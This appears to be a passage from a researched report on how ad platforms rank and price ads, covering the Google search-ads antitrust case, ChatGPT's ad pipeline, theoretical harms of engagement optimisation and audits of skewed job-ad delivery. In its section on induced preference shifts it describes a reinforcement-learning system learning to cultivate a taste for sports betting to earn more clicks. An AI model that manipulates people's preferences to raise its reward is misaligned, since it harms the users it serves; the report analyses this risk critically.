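These signals go further beyond predicted response than anything in Google's formula. Hiding an ad is a fairly clear sign of dislike, and a model that detects withheld information can lower the score of an ad even if its headline gets plenty of clicks.

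The quality penalty for a teaser headline has to be large enough to offset the extra clicks, though. Suppose the advertiser behind Ad B rewrites its headline as a teaser, and the click rate rises from 4% to 5%. At a bid of $1.50, the first part of the score rises from 0.06 to 0.075. If the quality score falls by less than 0.015, the teaser does better in the auction than the honest headline. Meta doesn't publish the size of its quality scores, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. The gain would be smaller for an advertiser who pays for purchases, since people who click out of curiosity rarely buy.

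The signals can also miss deceptive ads, because people hide ads that annoy them, and someone the ad has fooled isn't annoyed yet. By the time a buyer learns that the shop was fake, the ad may have stopped running, or the buyer may be unable to find it.

Meta has also adjusted bids in the same auction to even out who sees certain ads, and it has made advertisers it suspects of fraud pay more through what it calls penalty bids.

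### The scores that advertisers see

Google's *About Quality Score for Search campaigns* describes a rating from 1 to 10 that Google shows advertisers for each keyword they have chosen. This Quality Score is a diagnostic meant to show where an ad might need work, and the page states that it is not an input to the auction. It is easy to confuse with the quality estimates that the auction does use.

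Google calculates Quality Score from three components: the expected click-through rate, how closely the ad matches the intent behind the search, and how relevant and useful the landing page is to people who click. Google grades each component as above average, average or below average by comparing the advertiser with others whose ads appeared for exactly the same search in the last 90 days.

The grades are therefore relative. If every ad for "miracle weight loss" is misleading, about half could still be above average. Quality Score is also much coarser than what the auction uses. Google says it may not reflect factors such as the person's device and location, the time of day and the ad's extra elements. A prediction for one impression can use all of these. A keyword without enough exactly matching searches gets no score, although its ads can still enter auctions.

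An advertiser also cannot work out pCTR or β from the score. A keyword rated 7 might beat a rival in a morning auction on one phone and lose to the same rival in an evening auction on another. Google advises advertisers not to optimise the score or treat it as a measure of performance.

Meta has similar diagnostics. It ranks an ad's perceived quality, expected engagement rate and expected conversion rate against ads that competed for the same audience, and reports each as above average, average or below average. These rankings are separate from the predictions Meta makes for a single auction.

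Anyone who studies ad quality through the visible scores is studying a summary that the companies prepared for their customers. Two of Google's three components, relevance and landing-page quality, concern something other than the chance of a click. But Hohnhold and colleagues found that both drive future clicking, so even a company interested only in long-run ad revenue would have reason to measure them.

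### Squashing, format pricing and random swaps

In a textbook second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid. But Google controls the numbers the auction compares, and the court found that it used this control to raise prices. The findings cover three adjustments.

*Squashing* raises the predicted click rate of a weaker ad towards that of the strongest. In the two-ad auction, suppose Google treats Ad A's click rate as 1.3% although its model predicts 1%. Ad A's score becomes 4.00 × 0.013 = 0.052. Ad B still wins with 0.06, so people see the same ad, but Ad B now has to match 0.052. Its price rises from $1.00 to 0.052 / 0.04 = $1.30 per click, although neither advertiser has changed its bid.

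| Click rate used for Ad A | Ad A's score | Winner | Price per click | Platform's income per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% (the real prediction) | 0.040 | Ad B | $1.00 | $40.00 |
| 1.3% | 0.052 | Ad B | $1.30 | $52.00 |
| 1.45% | 0.058 | Ad B | $1.45 | $58.00 |
| 1.6% | 0.064 | Ad A | $3.75 | $37.50 |

In the last row, the platform has squashed the scores too much. Ad A wins, but its true click rate is only 1%, so the platform collects $3.75 on ten clicks. Squashing earns the platform the most when it brings the runner-up close to the winner without letting it overtake.

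A click is worth $1.50 to Ad B's advertiser, so it still makes money on each one at $1.30. Its profit per thousand impressions falls from $20 to $8, and the platform gains the other $12. The advertiser has no reason to leave, and it can't tell what happened because the price would also rise if a competitor bid more.

Squashing can have a legitimate purpose, since lifting weaker ads can also give the platform data on ads that its model has underrated. This is a reason to raise an ad's predicted rate when the prediction is uncertain, but not when the platform has already measured the rate well.

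*Format pricing* concerns the extra elements that Google can attach to a text ad, such as additional links or a phone number. They make the ad bigger and bring in more clicks. If they lift Ad B's click rate from 4% to 5%, its price per click under the plain second-price rule would fall to 0.04 / 0.05 = $0.80. The advertiser would then get 50 clicks per thousand impressions instead of 40, for the same $40.

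With format pricing, Google charges for them. If it charged $1.00 for each of the ten, the advertiser would pay $50, and the average price would return to $1.00. Some charge is reasonable, because the larger ad takes up space that another ad or an ordinary search result could have used. But no rival's bid determines the amount, so Google chooses it.

The *randomised second-price auction* sometimes swaps ads whose scores are close, so the ad with the highest score doesn't always win. Ad B could safely cut its bid to $1.10 in the ordinary auction, but with random swaps it would lose some impressions because the scores would be closer. This gives advertisers who had been bidding less than a click was worth to them a reason to bid more, and each higher bid raises the price for the advertiser ranked just above. AdExchanger's *The DOJ Wins Its Search Antitrust Case Against Google* reports that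 an email read out at the trial showed Adam Juda, a Google vice-president responsible for search-ad quality, joking about having to tell advertisers that "we randomly disable you if you don't bid high enough".

A swap also has a cost for the person searching. Each time it happens, they see an ad that Google's own score puts second.

Jerry Dischler, then head of Google's ads business, testified that changes to the auctions had raised prices by about 5% for a typical advertiser and perhaps 10% on some queries. If advertisers bought as many clicks as before, a 5% rise on the $224.5 billion that Google earned from search and its other own properties in 2025 would be worth about $11 billion a year. The true figure would be lower, since some advertisers cut back when prices rise and not all of this revenue comes from search text ads. AdExchanger also reports that Dischler acknowledged Google had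 repeatedly raised search-ad prices, without telling advertisers, to hit revenue targets, a practice he called "shaking the cushions".

### Google's defence, the ruling and the remedy

Google argued in its defence that its ads had improved. An advertiser can pay more per click and be no worse off if clicks become more likely to lead to sales. For example, if both the price of a click and the share of clicks that lead to a sale rise by 30%, the cost per sale stays the same. Better prediction plausibly makes clicks more likely to lead to sales, and in the live trials, new models produced more conversions from the same impressions.

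The defence works better for prices in general than for squashing. In the worked example, Ad B's advertiser pays 30% more, although the same people click on the same ad at the same rate. To defend squashing, Google would have to show that it improved the ads people saw over time, for instance by finding good ads that Google's model had underrated.

The court sided with the plaintiffs. The US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of slides prepared for questioning the economist Mark Israel, quotes the court's finding that Google charged "supracompetitive prices" for text ads, profitably raising them substantially above the competitive level. The court also found that the product had got worse, because advertisers received less information about which searches had triggered their ads and could no longer opt out of having their keywords matched to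 similar searches.

A second decision, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), set out remedies. It requires Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions, both to make text-ad pricing more transparent and to stop Google from raising prices by secretly fine-tuning the auctions. Google must also supply search results and text ads to qualifying competitors, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own search technology.

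The court also refused to require Google to share its ads data with competitors, give advertisers detailed data on individual queries, or restore the option of bidding only on an exact keyword. It had earlier counted the loss of query information and keyword control as harm to advertisers, but it found that the plaintiffs had not shown that the last two measures would promote competition.

Requiring Google to disclose auction changes is a modest remedy for the pricing adjustments. An advertiser who knows about a change can compare prices before and after it, and a journalist or regulator can ask why Google made it. But the requirement doesn't limit the price. It also doesn't reveal pCTR or β for any ad, so Ad B's advertiser still couldn't tell how much of a $1.30 price came from its competitor and how much from Google.

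The judgment lasts six years, starting 60 days after its entry, and a technical committee helps enforce it. Google appealed in January 2026.

The trial produced about the best evidence anyone outside Google is likely to get on whether the pricing adjustments existed and what they were for. Google's staff testified under oath, the plaintiffs could compare internal emails with the company's public explanations, and both sides had experts who could challenge the other's figures.

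The court had to decide whether Google held monopoly power and abused it, and high prices for advertisers were evidence of that. The parties were not arguing about whether people were better or worse off for seeing one ad rather than another, so the case produced little evidence on that question. The judge also admitted in the 2025 decision to having no expertise in buying and selling search text ads.

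The court record is also dated, because the trial took place in autumn 2023 and much of the internal evidence was older. Google may since have changed, replaced or stopped using the adjustments, and we can't tell which from the findings. Search was also changing quickly. According to the 2025 decision, no witness at the original trial had said that chatbots posed a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the later hearing made them the central issue.

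### How ChatGPT selects ads

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), by 31 August the ad business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by then, so this was roughly a dollar a year per user, including the many who don't see ads.

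ChatGPT's ads appear below its answers. OpenAI does not show them to people on the Plus, Pro or business plans, or to accounts it identifies as belonging to users under 18, according to *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers that the company was still updating in November 2026.

A conversation gives an advertising system more information than a search query does. Someone may mention a budget, a bad knee and a trip to Norway before asking which boots to buy. OpenAI lists the context and intent of the current conversation among its signals, along with the ad's text and landing page. If the user has left ad personalisation on, the system also draws on selected information from their wider use of ChatGPT.

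Advertisers can supply *context hints*, descriptions of the conversations or topics where their product might be relevant. The hints guide matching, but they don't work as exact-match keywords or guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* advises advertisers to write clear, specific copy about what the product does and for whom, because such ads are more likely to be relevant.

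OpenAI published an account of the system's design on its *Engineering* pages on 21 October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), which appeared the next day, describes the main steps:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, and uses them to find ads that might match.
2. A language model trained for the task interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
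3. Separate checks test each candidate for eligibility, relevance and engagement, while filters apply targeting and policy rules, manage budgets and remove duplicates.
4. An auction tool, rather than the language model, determines placement and price.
5. A last check can hold back an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late, and a different model writes a neutral introduction for each ad that appears.

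The first step is a form of retrieval, as in Meta's system, and the auction is also familiar. Having a language model read the whole conversation and propose ads is new. If that model systematically favoured well-known brands, for example, it would affect advertisers before any bidding began.

OpenAI calls its ad auction "relevance-weighted" and second-price. It says the auction is meant to maximise value for both advertisers and users, but gives no formula. Advertisers can buy impressions or clicks, or have the system optimise for conversions. In one version of the conversion option, they still pay for each valid click, whether or not a sale follows. OpenAI introduced bidding by the click in May (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026).

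Part of the missing formula can be inferred. If one advertiser offers $50 per thousand impressions and another offers $4 per click, the system can compare them only by predicting clicks. The per-click offer is worth $40 per thousand impressions at a 1% click rate and $80 at 2%, so which offer wins depends on the predicted rate. ChatGPT's auction therefore probably depends on something like pCTR, as Google's does.

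The word "weighted" suggests that OpenAI multiplies by relevance instead of adding it. If so, quality would affect an ad's score differently than at Google or Meta. If Ad A had a relevance weight of 1 and Ad B, which fits the conversation poorly, had a weight of 0.6, Ad B's score would fall from 0.06 to 0.036 and Ad A would win with 0.04. At the same 0.6 weight, the law firm with the $50 bid would also lose 40% of its score, so poor relevance would hurt it more than a fixed penalty of 1 cent.

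It is uncertain whether relevance matters this much in practice, and the early evidence is mixed. In a March 2026 update on its ad trial, OpenAI reported that few people dismissed the ads, that measures of consumer trust had not changed, and that relevance was improving as the system learned from feedback. But a low dismissal rate is hard to interpret, because people may find an ad useful or may not look at it. Google's work on ads blindness gives some reason to suspect the second.

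MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports data showing that ChatGPT placed ads in conversations on unrelated topics and got clicks at a reasonable rate, but that problems appeared after the click. Any score that relies on clicks to measure relevance can miss such problems. A system trained on clicks alone would count those placements as successes. To detect the problems, it would need data on what people did after clicking, which OpenAI collects from advertisers who set up conversion measurement.

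OpenAI recommends that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click, but Osmundson (2026), in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads*, found advertisers paying from $3 to $22. Differences in competition and click rates could produce this range without squashing or a similar adjustment. OpenAI had published no benchmarks that would let an advertiser judge whether $22 was reasonable.

The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers can now set budgets, place bids and upload ads through software from two advertising-technology firms, Magnite and PubMatic, while OpenAI's own ads system stays in control.

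OpenAI has said that ads do not shape ChatGPT's answers, and EconoTimes reports that the ad system uses separate services, models and code. This separation prevents a fault in the ad system from delaying an answer and makes it less likely that ads directly influence the wording. But ads could still influence answers through people's decisions about training. If some kinds of answer lead to more ad clicks, a company that earns money from those clicks has a reason to favour those answers when it next trains the chatbot.

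## Why accurate prediction can still do harm: theoretical results

The live trials and the Google case did not measure whether people are better off when a platform predicts their behaviour more accurately. Theorists study this question by modelling a simplified platform and working out what follows. Their proofs show that a harm can happen under stated assumptions. This section covers five such arguments and then two results about fairness. For each, it is still unclear how closely real platforms match the assumptions.

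### Clicks and time spent as measures of benefit

A platform that wants to please its users has to infer what they want, mostly from records of what they did. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

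Their model describes someone scrolling through a feed. The person has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a deliberate side, which weighs up whether to stay. Only the deliberate side's benefit counts as the person's real benefit. Three numbers describe the feed:

- v is the average value of an item while the deliberate side is still interested.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate side is still interested.
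- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the person moves on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this *moreishness*.

Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. On average, the person wants to see 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. After that they see another p/(1 − p) items on impulse and lose W on each.

Expected items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

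Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the person doesn't open the app at all. With W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Expected items seen | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the person stays away) | 0 |

As the feed becomes more moreish, the person makes longer visits and gets less out of them, until they abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest visits leaves the person with no net benefit. In this example that level is 10/11, and visits average 20 items. The platform could also reach an average of 20 items by raising q to 0.95 and keeping moreishness at zero, but the person's net benefit would then be 20. The platform therefore can't distinguish the two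 feeds by average visit length.

The platform in this model has no commercial motive. It tries to make people happy but fails because it assumes that what they do shows what they want. A platform that earns money from every ad slot has less reason to look for this mistake.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people, though, because it may also be more enjoyable. For example, if v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, the net benefit climbs from 10 to about 14.7 at p = 0.68, then falls to zero near p = 0.95. The best defence of engagement as a target is another theorem in the same paper, which shows that maximising engagement gives people nearly the best possible result if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, every item's average value is within 0.02 of 2, and the best feed for the person gives 10 items and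 a net benefit of 10. By the theorem, maximising engagement then reduces that benefit by at most about 0.5.

Surveys can help measure whether a real feed meets those conditions. If people say they wanted to see 10 items and the logs show they saw 14, the four extra items imply a moreishness of 0.8. The formulas describe how long visits last, so they don't show how often people regret clicking an ad. A platform could find that out by asking buyers some weeks later whether they were glad they bought.

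### Predicting a purchase without causing it

A predicted purchase rate doesn't distinguish purchases the ad causes from those that would have happened anyway. Suppose X has a 10% chance of buying if shown an ad and a 9% chance otherwise, while Y has a 4% chance if shown it and a 1% chance otherwise. An advertiser can afford 1,000 impressions and must choose between 1,000 people like X and 1,000 people like Y.

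| Who sees the ad | Purchases by people like X | Purchases by people like Y | Total purchases | Purchases credited to the ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| People like X | 100 | 10 | 110 | 100 |
| People like Y | 90 | 40 | 130 | 40 |

A system that ranks people by predicted action rate picks people like X, at 10%, over people like Y, at 4%, and its report to the advertiser looks excellent. But the ad causes only 10 purchases among people like X, compared with 30 among people like Y. Better calibration wouldn't help, because both predicted rates are already correct.

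In *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection*, Xu, Shao and colleagues (2015) propose bidding in proportion to the *lift*, the increase in the probability of a conversion that the ad causes. They assume *last-touch attribution*, in which the advertiser gives all the credit for a conversion to whichever company showed the last ad. Under that rule, they prove that bidding on lift brings the advertiser more conversions in total for the same number of credited ones, but costs the bidding company more. If the advertiser pays $100 per credited purchase, the company earns an average of $10 from an impression shown to X and $4 from one shown to Y. It therefore has a reason to choose X even if it knows exactly how much greater the lift is for Y.

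The same researchers tested bidding on lift in five advertisers' campaigns at Yahoo. They split users at random into three equal groups. Yahoo's system bid nothing for the first group, bid on predicted action rates for the second and bid on lift for the third, with equal budgets for the second and third. Over three weeks, compared with bidding nothing, bidding on predicted action rates produced 1,406 more conversions and bidding on lift produced 3,672 more. The ad space for the lift group cost Yahoo 9% more. One advertiser accounts for about three quarters of the extra conversions, and for the advertiser with the smallest gain, the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

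Later systems support the same conclusion. *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022) combines predictions of lift and clicks so that the method works when advertisers pay by the click, and reports the best cost per caused conversion. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at LinkedIn that replaced the usual scores with estimates of what each marketing message or notification would change. LinkedIn's main measure of long-term value rose by 7.2%.

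The strongest reply is that lift is much harder to estimate than the chance of a purchase. With 1,000 people like X who saw the ad and 1,000 who didn't, the typical error in the estimated lift is about 1.3 percentage points, larger than the true lift of 1 point. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) argues that an advertiser only needs to rank the most persuadable people first. If likely buyers are also the easiest to persuade, a precise prediction of purchases may rank people better than a noisy estimate of lift.

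They illustrate this with data on 14 million users from Criteo, an advertising company that had chosen at random who would see ads. They compared a model that estimated the ad's effect on each person with a simpler one that predicted only who would convert without an ad. The simpler model's training data included nobody who had seen an ad, yet it was at least as good at choosing whom to target at every level of spending.

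An advertiser can't tell in advance whether prediction will fail, as in the example of X and Y, which was chosen to make it fail, or succeed, as it happened to do with Criteo's users. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), a field experiment on the renewal of student financial aid, found that nudges may work best on students who were already likely to renew. Targeting the students least likely to renew might therefore have wasted the nudges. The paper concludes that prediction without an experiment could have led to a bad policy.

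Meta now lets advertisers aim for conversions that their ads cause. Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* describes this as an opt-in setting. AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data* reports that the setting uses a model trained on thousands of past campaigns, so advertisers don't have to withhold ads from anyone. The model's figure for a new campaign is therefore also a prediction, and checking it would require a comparison group that sees no ads.

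### Thin data on people the system rarely serves

A platform's logs cover only the ads that people saw, so an early underestimate of an ad's click rate can last. Suppose an ad has a true click rate of 2% among both younger and older users and needs a predicted rate of at least 1% to win. A very simple system estimates the rate for each group from the clicks so far, starting with 500 impressions for younger users and 100 for older ones, because fewer older people use the app. The estimate for older users starts below 1% only if the 100 impressions bring no clicks, which has a probability of 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. The estimate for younger users starts below 1% if the 500 impressions bring four clicks or fewer, which has a probability of about 3%. Of 1,000 equally good ads, roughly 130 would immediately stop being shown to older users, but only about 30 would stop being shown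 to younger users.

Overestimates don't last as long. If an ad with a true click rate of 2% happens to get five clicks from its first 100 impressions, it keeps winning auctions, and further data pulls the estimate down from 5% towards 2%. Engineers may not notice the underestimates either, because they test the model on logged impressions, and ads that aren't shown don't produce any.

This example assumes that the system always acts on its best estimate and learns about each group separately, but real systems do neither so strictly. A model with embeddings can apply what it learns from younger users to older ones, which helps if their tastes are similar. Platforms can also explore, by showing some ads to learn about them. Another 1,000 impressions for older users would produce about 20 clicks and put the estimate close to 2%. Wei and colleagues included this kind of exploration at LinkedIn,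 concentrating on cases where the model's predictions were uncertain. However, exploration also means that some people see ads that turn out to be worse for them.

This problem also affects purchase data less than click data, because people can buy without having seen the ad. Xu and colleagues found that for over 90% of the conversions advertisers reported, Yahoo's system had not recently shown the person one of the advertiser's ads, so they trained their model on all users.

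Small groups can lose out even when every estimate is right. *Ethical Bandits* discusses *multi-armed bandits*, algorithms that try several options and gradually favour whichever performs best. Suppose a home page has room for one item. The 70% majority clicks on item A 10% of the time and on item B 2% of the time, and the other 30% do the reverse. Across all visitors, A averages 7.6% and B 4.4%, so a bandit that treats everyone alike settles on A. Personalisation would solve this, but only with enough data on the minority to recognise their tastes. How often this happens on a large platform depends on how much the platform tries other options and for which users, which could be determined only from its own records.

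### Rewards for changing what people want

In all these examples, people's tastes stay the same. Kleinberg and colleagues note that in models of addictive substances, by contrast, past consumption changes what a person gets from the next dose. If ads or posts can also change tastes, a system may be able to earn more by changing them than by satisfying them. Researchers call such a change an *induced preference shift*.

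Suppose a platform will show someone 1,000 ads, either all for shoes or all for sports betting. The person clicks on 3% of shoe ads throughout. They click on 2% of the first 500 betting ads, by which point they have acquired a taste for betting, and on 6% of the rest.

A system that predicts one response at a time compares a 3% click rate for shoe ads with 2% for betting ads and shows the shoe ads, which bring 30 clicks from 1,000 impressions. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system to choose actions that maximise its total reward, here clicks, over a sequence. A system trained this way would show the betting ads, because they bring 10 clicks from the first 500 impressions and 30 from the next 500, or 40 in all. Its designers need not have intended to encourage gambling. The system would only have to learn from past sequences that people who saw many betting ads clicked more later on. More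 accurate predictions of how tastes develop would make the strategy more reliable.

One-step prediction can shift tastes too. If the person's initial click rate on betting ads were 3.5%, the one-step system would show those ads, and the person would develop a taste for them as a side effect. But the system would never show ads that get fewer clicks now to create a taste that brings more clicks later.

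The argument holds only if ads can change tastes, the system's reward includes later responses, and the system has enough data to connect those responses to ads shown long before. The ranking models that Meta and others describe mostly predict the next response, so they fit the one-step case better. LinkedIn's system explores and optimises for long-term value, but this doesn't show that it changes what people want.

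A long-term reward can help or harm people, depending on which outcomes it includes. Google's β, for instance, can protect people by penalising ads that make them less likely to click in future.

Not every change of taste is a harm. Someone may be glad that an ad introduced them to climbing. If ads give someone a taste for betting, they were well chosen by that person's later tastes but not by their earlier ones, and mathematics can't settle which standard to use. A designer could penalise the system for changing tastes more than they would have changed anyway, but would need to know how people's tastes change without the system's influence. Finding out would take an experiment that varies what people see for months and measures what they want afterwards, as well as what they click.

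### Competition for the same people

Delivery can be skewed even if an ad is equally relevant to everyone and nobody's tastes change. Suppose an employer bids the same amount to show a job ad to men and women, and the model correctly predicts the same response from both, so the ad's auction score is 0.02 for everyone. For men, the strongest rival ad always scores 0.015. For women, the strongest rival scores 0.015 in half the auctions and 0.025 in the other half, perhaps because shops pay more to reach women. In 1,000 auctions for each sex, the job ad wins every auction for men but only 500 for women, so two thirds of its impressions go to men.

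*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists competition as one of three main causes of delivery skew, along with predicted relevance and differences in how often groups respond to ads. It cites a study in which science and engineering job ads reached more men because women cost more to reach.

Women may lose something of value even when the auction shows them ads with higher scores, because the scores mostly measure what an impression is worth to advertisers. A shop may gain more from one impression than an employer does, although the woman who sees it would have gained far more from the job.

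The employer could also bid more for women, but US advertisers can't target housing, job or credit ads by gender. *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, by Yuan, Aseri and Mukhopadhyay, models advertisers who adjust their spending when the rules change. In the model, requiring an employer to bid equally for all groups can weaken competition and in some cases widen the gap. If the platform also raises the employer's bid or budget until both groups see the ad equally often, the gap closes and the platform's revenue may rise. INFORMS's *New Research Finds That an ‘Equal Treatment’ Approach to Economic Opportunity Advertising* (2026), a press release about the paper, explains that advertisers can then no longer avoid competing by concentrating on different groups. Data on advertisers' bids would be needed to test whether they behave this way.

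### Fair advertisers and an unfair result

Competition also creates a problem for anyone who checks each advertiser separately for fairness. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) uses a standard called *individual fairness*, which requires that two people who are similar for the purpose of a decision have similar chances of each outcome. For example, two people may be similar as job applicants but different as shoppers.

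Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its ad with probability 50%. A household-goods shop bids on Ana with probability 80%, because she is furnishing a flat, and on Ben with probability 20%. The shop wins whenever both advertisers bid, so Ana sees the job ad with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% and Ben with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, even though each advertiser is fair by its own measure.

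Dwork and Ilvento prove that this problem is general. For any two decisions with non-trivial measures of similarity, some pair of individually fair advertisers will produce an unfair result when they compete, whatever rule picks the winner. An auditor who approves each advertiser separately therefore can't conclude that the whole system is fair, although the theorem doesn't rule out fair results for some pairs.

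Their remedy, RandomizeThenClassify, picks one advertiser at random before looking at the person, and only that advertiser decides whether to show its ad. If each is picked half the time, Ana and Ben both see the job ad with probability 25%. But the chosen advertiser may not want the slot, so the two advertisers fill an average of 50% of these slots, down from 75%. The choice also doesn't depend on how much each would have paid.

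When the highest bid always wins, a one-cent difference can decide who sees an ad, so two very similar people may see different ones. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (Chawla and Jagadeesan, 2020) proposes an auction that instead gives people similar chances of seeing each ad if all the advertisers value them similarly. The auction comes close to the best possible trade-off between fairness and total value. Its basic fairness condition doesn't help Ana, because the shop values her and the other person so differently.

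### Equality by showing fewer ads

Suppose a regulator requires the platform to show the job ad to men and women equally often. The platform can comply in several ways. In the auctions above, the scores are in dollars per impression and the winner pays the runner-up's score:

| How the platform complies | Men | Women | Total impressions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | $22.50 |
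| Show the ad to fewer men | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | $15.00 |
| Bid more for women on the same budget | 687 | 687 | 1,374 | $22.48 |
| Bid more for women and keep the total | 750 | 750 | 1,500 | $25.00 |

Showing the ad to fewer men satisfies the rule even if women see it no more often than before. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, which means making groups equal by taking something from one and giving nothing to the other.

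*Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) simulates a platform required to equalise an ad's delivery between men and women. In each run, 1,000 men and 1,000 women had varying chances of clicking on an ad for an opportunity such as a job. The platform knew those chances exactly and showed the ad whenever it expected to earn more from it than from the alternative. The researchers then raised what the platform could earn by showing women something else. When those earnings were high, the most profitable way to equalise delivery was to show the ad to fewer men and the same number of women. When they were high enough, the platform earned most by showing the ad to nobody.

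When the researchers also required the platform to keep the total number of impressions the same, women saw the ad more often and the platform bore the cost. Levelling down therefore depends on how the rule is written, and it also depends on the market. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) reports that, in a redesigned auction tested on Yahoo data, each advertiser could reach different types of user evenly with a minor loss of revenue and only a small change in audience size.

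The cost also depends on how fairness is defined. In another simulation, men clicked about 4.8% of the time on average and women as little as 0.5%. Showing the ad to equal shares of men and women cost the platform up to 4% of its income from those auctions. Equalising the click-through rates of the men and women who saw the ad cost about 0.01%, but equal click-through rates don't guarantee that women see the ad as often as men.

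Baumann and colleagues left out the details of the auction and assumed perfect predictions, so their results show what a profit-seeking platform might do rather than what any platform has done. Imana and colleagues point out that the terms of Meta's settlement over housing ads would allow levelling down. A reviewer who sees only the proportions of men and women can't detect levelling down, because all three ways of complying in the table produce an even split. The reviewer would also need to know how many people in each group saw the ad and how many would have seen it without the rule.

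## Who is shown job, housing and education ads: paired-ad tests

Anyone can buy an ad on Facebook, Google or LinkedIn and read the platform's report on who saw it. Researchers use these reports to measure *delivery skew*, a difference in demographic make-up between the people who saw an ad and a stated comparison group. A fair comparison is hard to find because more men than women may see an ad for reasons unrelated to how the platform ranks it.

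### Early findings and the price of reaching women

In 2013, Latanya Sweeney studied the ads that Google showed beside searches for people's names. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) reports that names given mostly to Black babies were significantly more likely to bring up ads suggesting an arrest record than names given mostly to white babies. An employer looking up two applicants might have seen such an ad for only one of them.

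Sweeney's method couldn't separate Google's algorithm from other possible causes. Advertisers might have competed differently for the two sets of names, or the system might have learned from people clicking more often on arrest ads beside Black names. Datta, Tschantz and Datta found in 2015 that female Google accounts were shown fewer ads for high-paying jobs, but they couldn't isolate the cause either.

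Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) bought ads promoting careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and aimed them at men and women alike, but more men saw them. Lack of interest among women was an unlikely reason, since women clicked at a higher rate than men. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that women are more expensive to reach because they click more readily.

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this explanation on Facebook by running the same ad to the same audience with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw the ad at very low budgets, but less than 45% at high budgets. An employer with little to spend could therefore reach mostly men without having chosen to. This result does not show whether the platform also rates the ad itself as more suitable for men. To test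 that, researchers have to hold price and competition constant.

### How a paired-ad test works

Ali and colleagues developed the paired-ad test, and later researchers have followed much the same steps. To measure skew by race, they proceed as follows:

1. They build an audience of known make-up. Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who saw an ad, but North Carolina's voter records are public and list each voter's name, address, gender and race. The researchers upload a list with, for example, only Black voters from around Raleigh and only white voters from around Charlotte. Facebook matches the list to its users, and only those users can see the ads.
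2. They run two ads at the same time with the same list, budget and objective. If few white users are online that day, or other advertisers are bidding heavily for them, both ads are affected equally.
3. They read the delivery report, which breaks down viewers by place. Anyone who saw an ad in Raleigh counts as Black, and anyone who saw it in Charlotte counts as white.
4. They calculate the share of Black viewers for each ad and test whether chance could explain the gap.
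5. They repeat the test with the places swapped. If people in Raleigh simply liked one of the ads better, the gap would now point the other way.

The test compares the two ads with each other, not with an even split. If 60% of each ad's viewers are Black, there is no skew between the ads, even though the list was half white.

The usual test for a gap between two shares divides the gap by its *standard error*, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce:

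Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of viewers, and s is the share among all viewers combined. If there were no real difference, Z would fall outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 in about one test in twenty.

Imana and his co-authors published counts for two LinkedIn job ads for delivery drivers, one at the pizza chain Domino's and one at the grocery service Instacart. LinkedIn doesn't report gender, so they inferred it from location in the same way.

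| Ad | Men | Women | Total | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's | 241 | 233 | 474 | 49.2% |
| Instacart | 194 | 232 | 426 | 54.5% |

The gap is 5.3 percentage points. Women are 465 of the 900 viewers, or 51.7%, so the standard error is √[0.517 × 0.483 × (1/474 + 1/426)] = 0.033, or 3.3 points. The z-score is 5.3 / 3.3, or about 1.6, which is too small to rule out chance.

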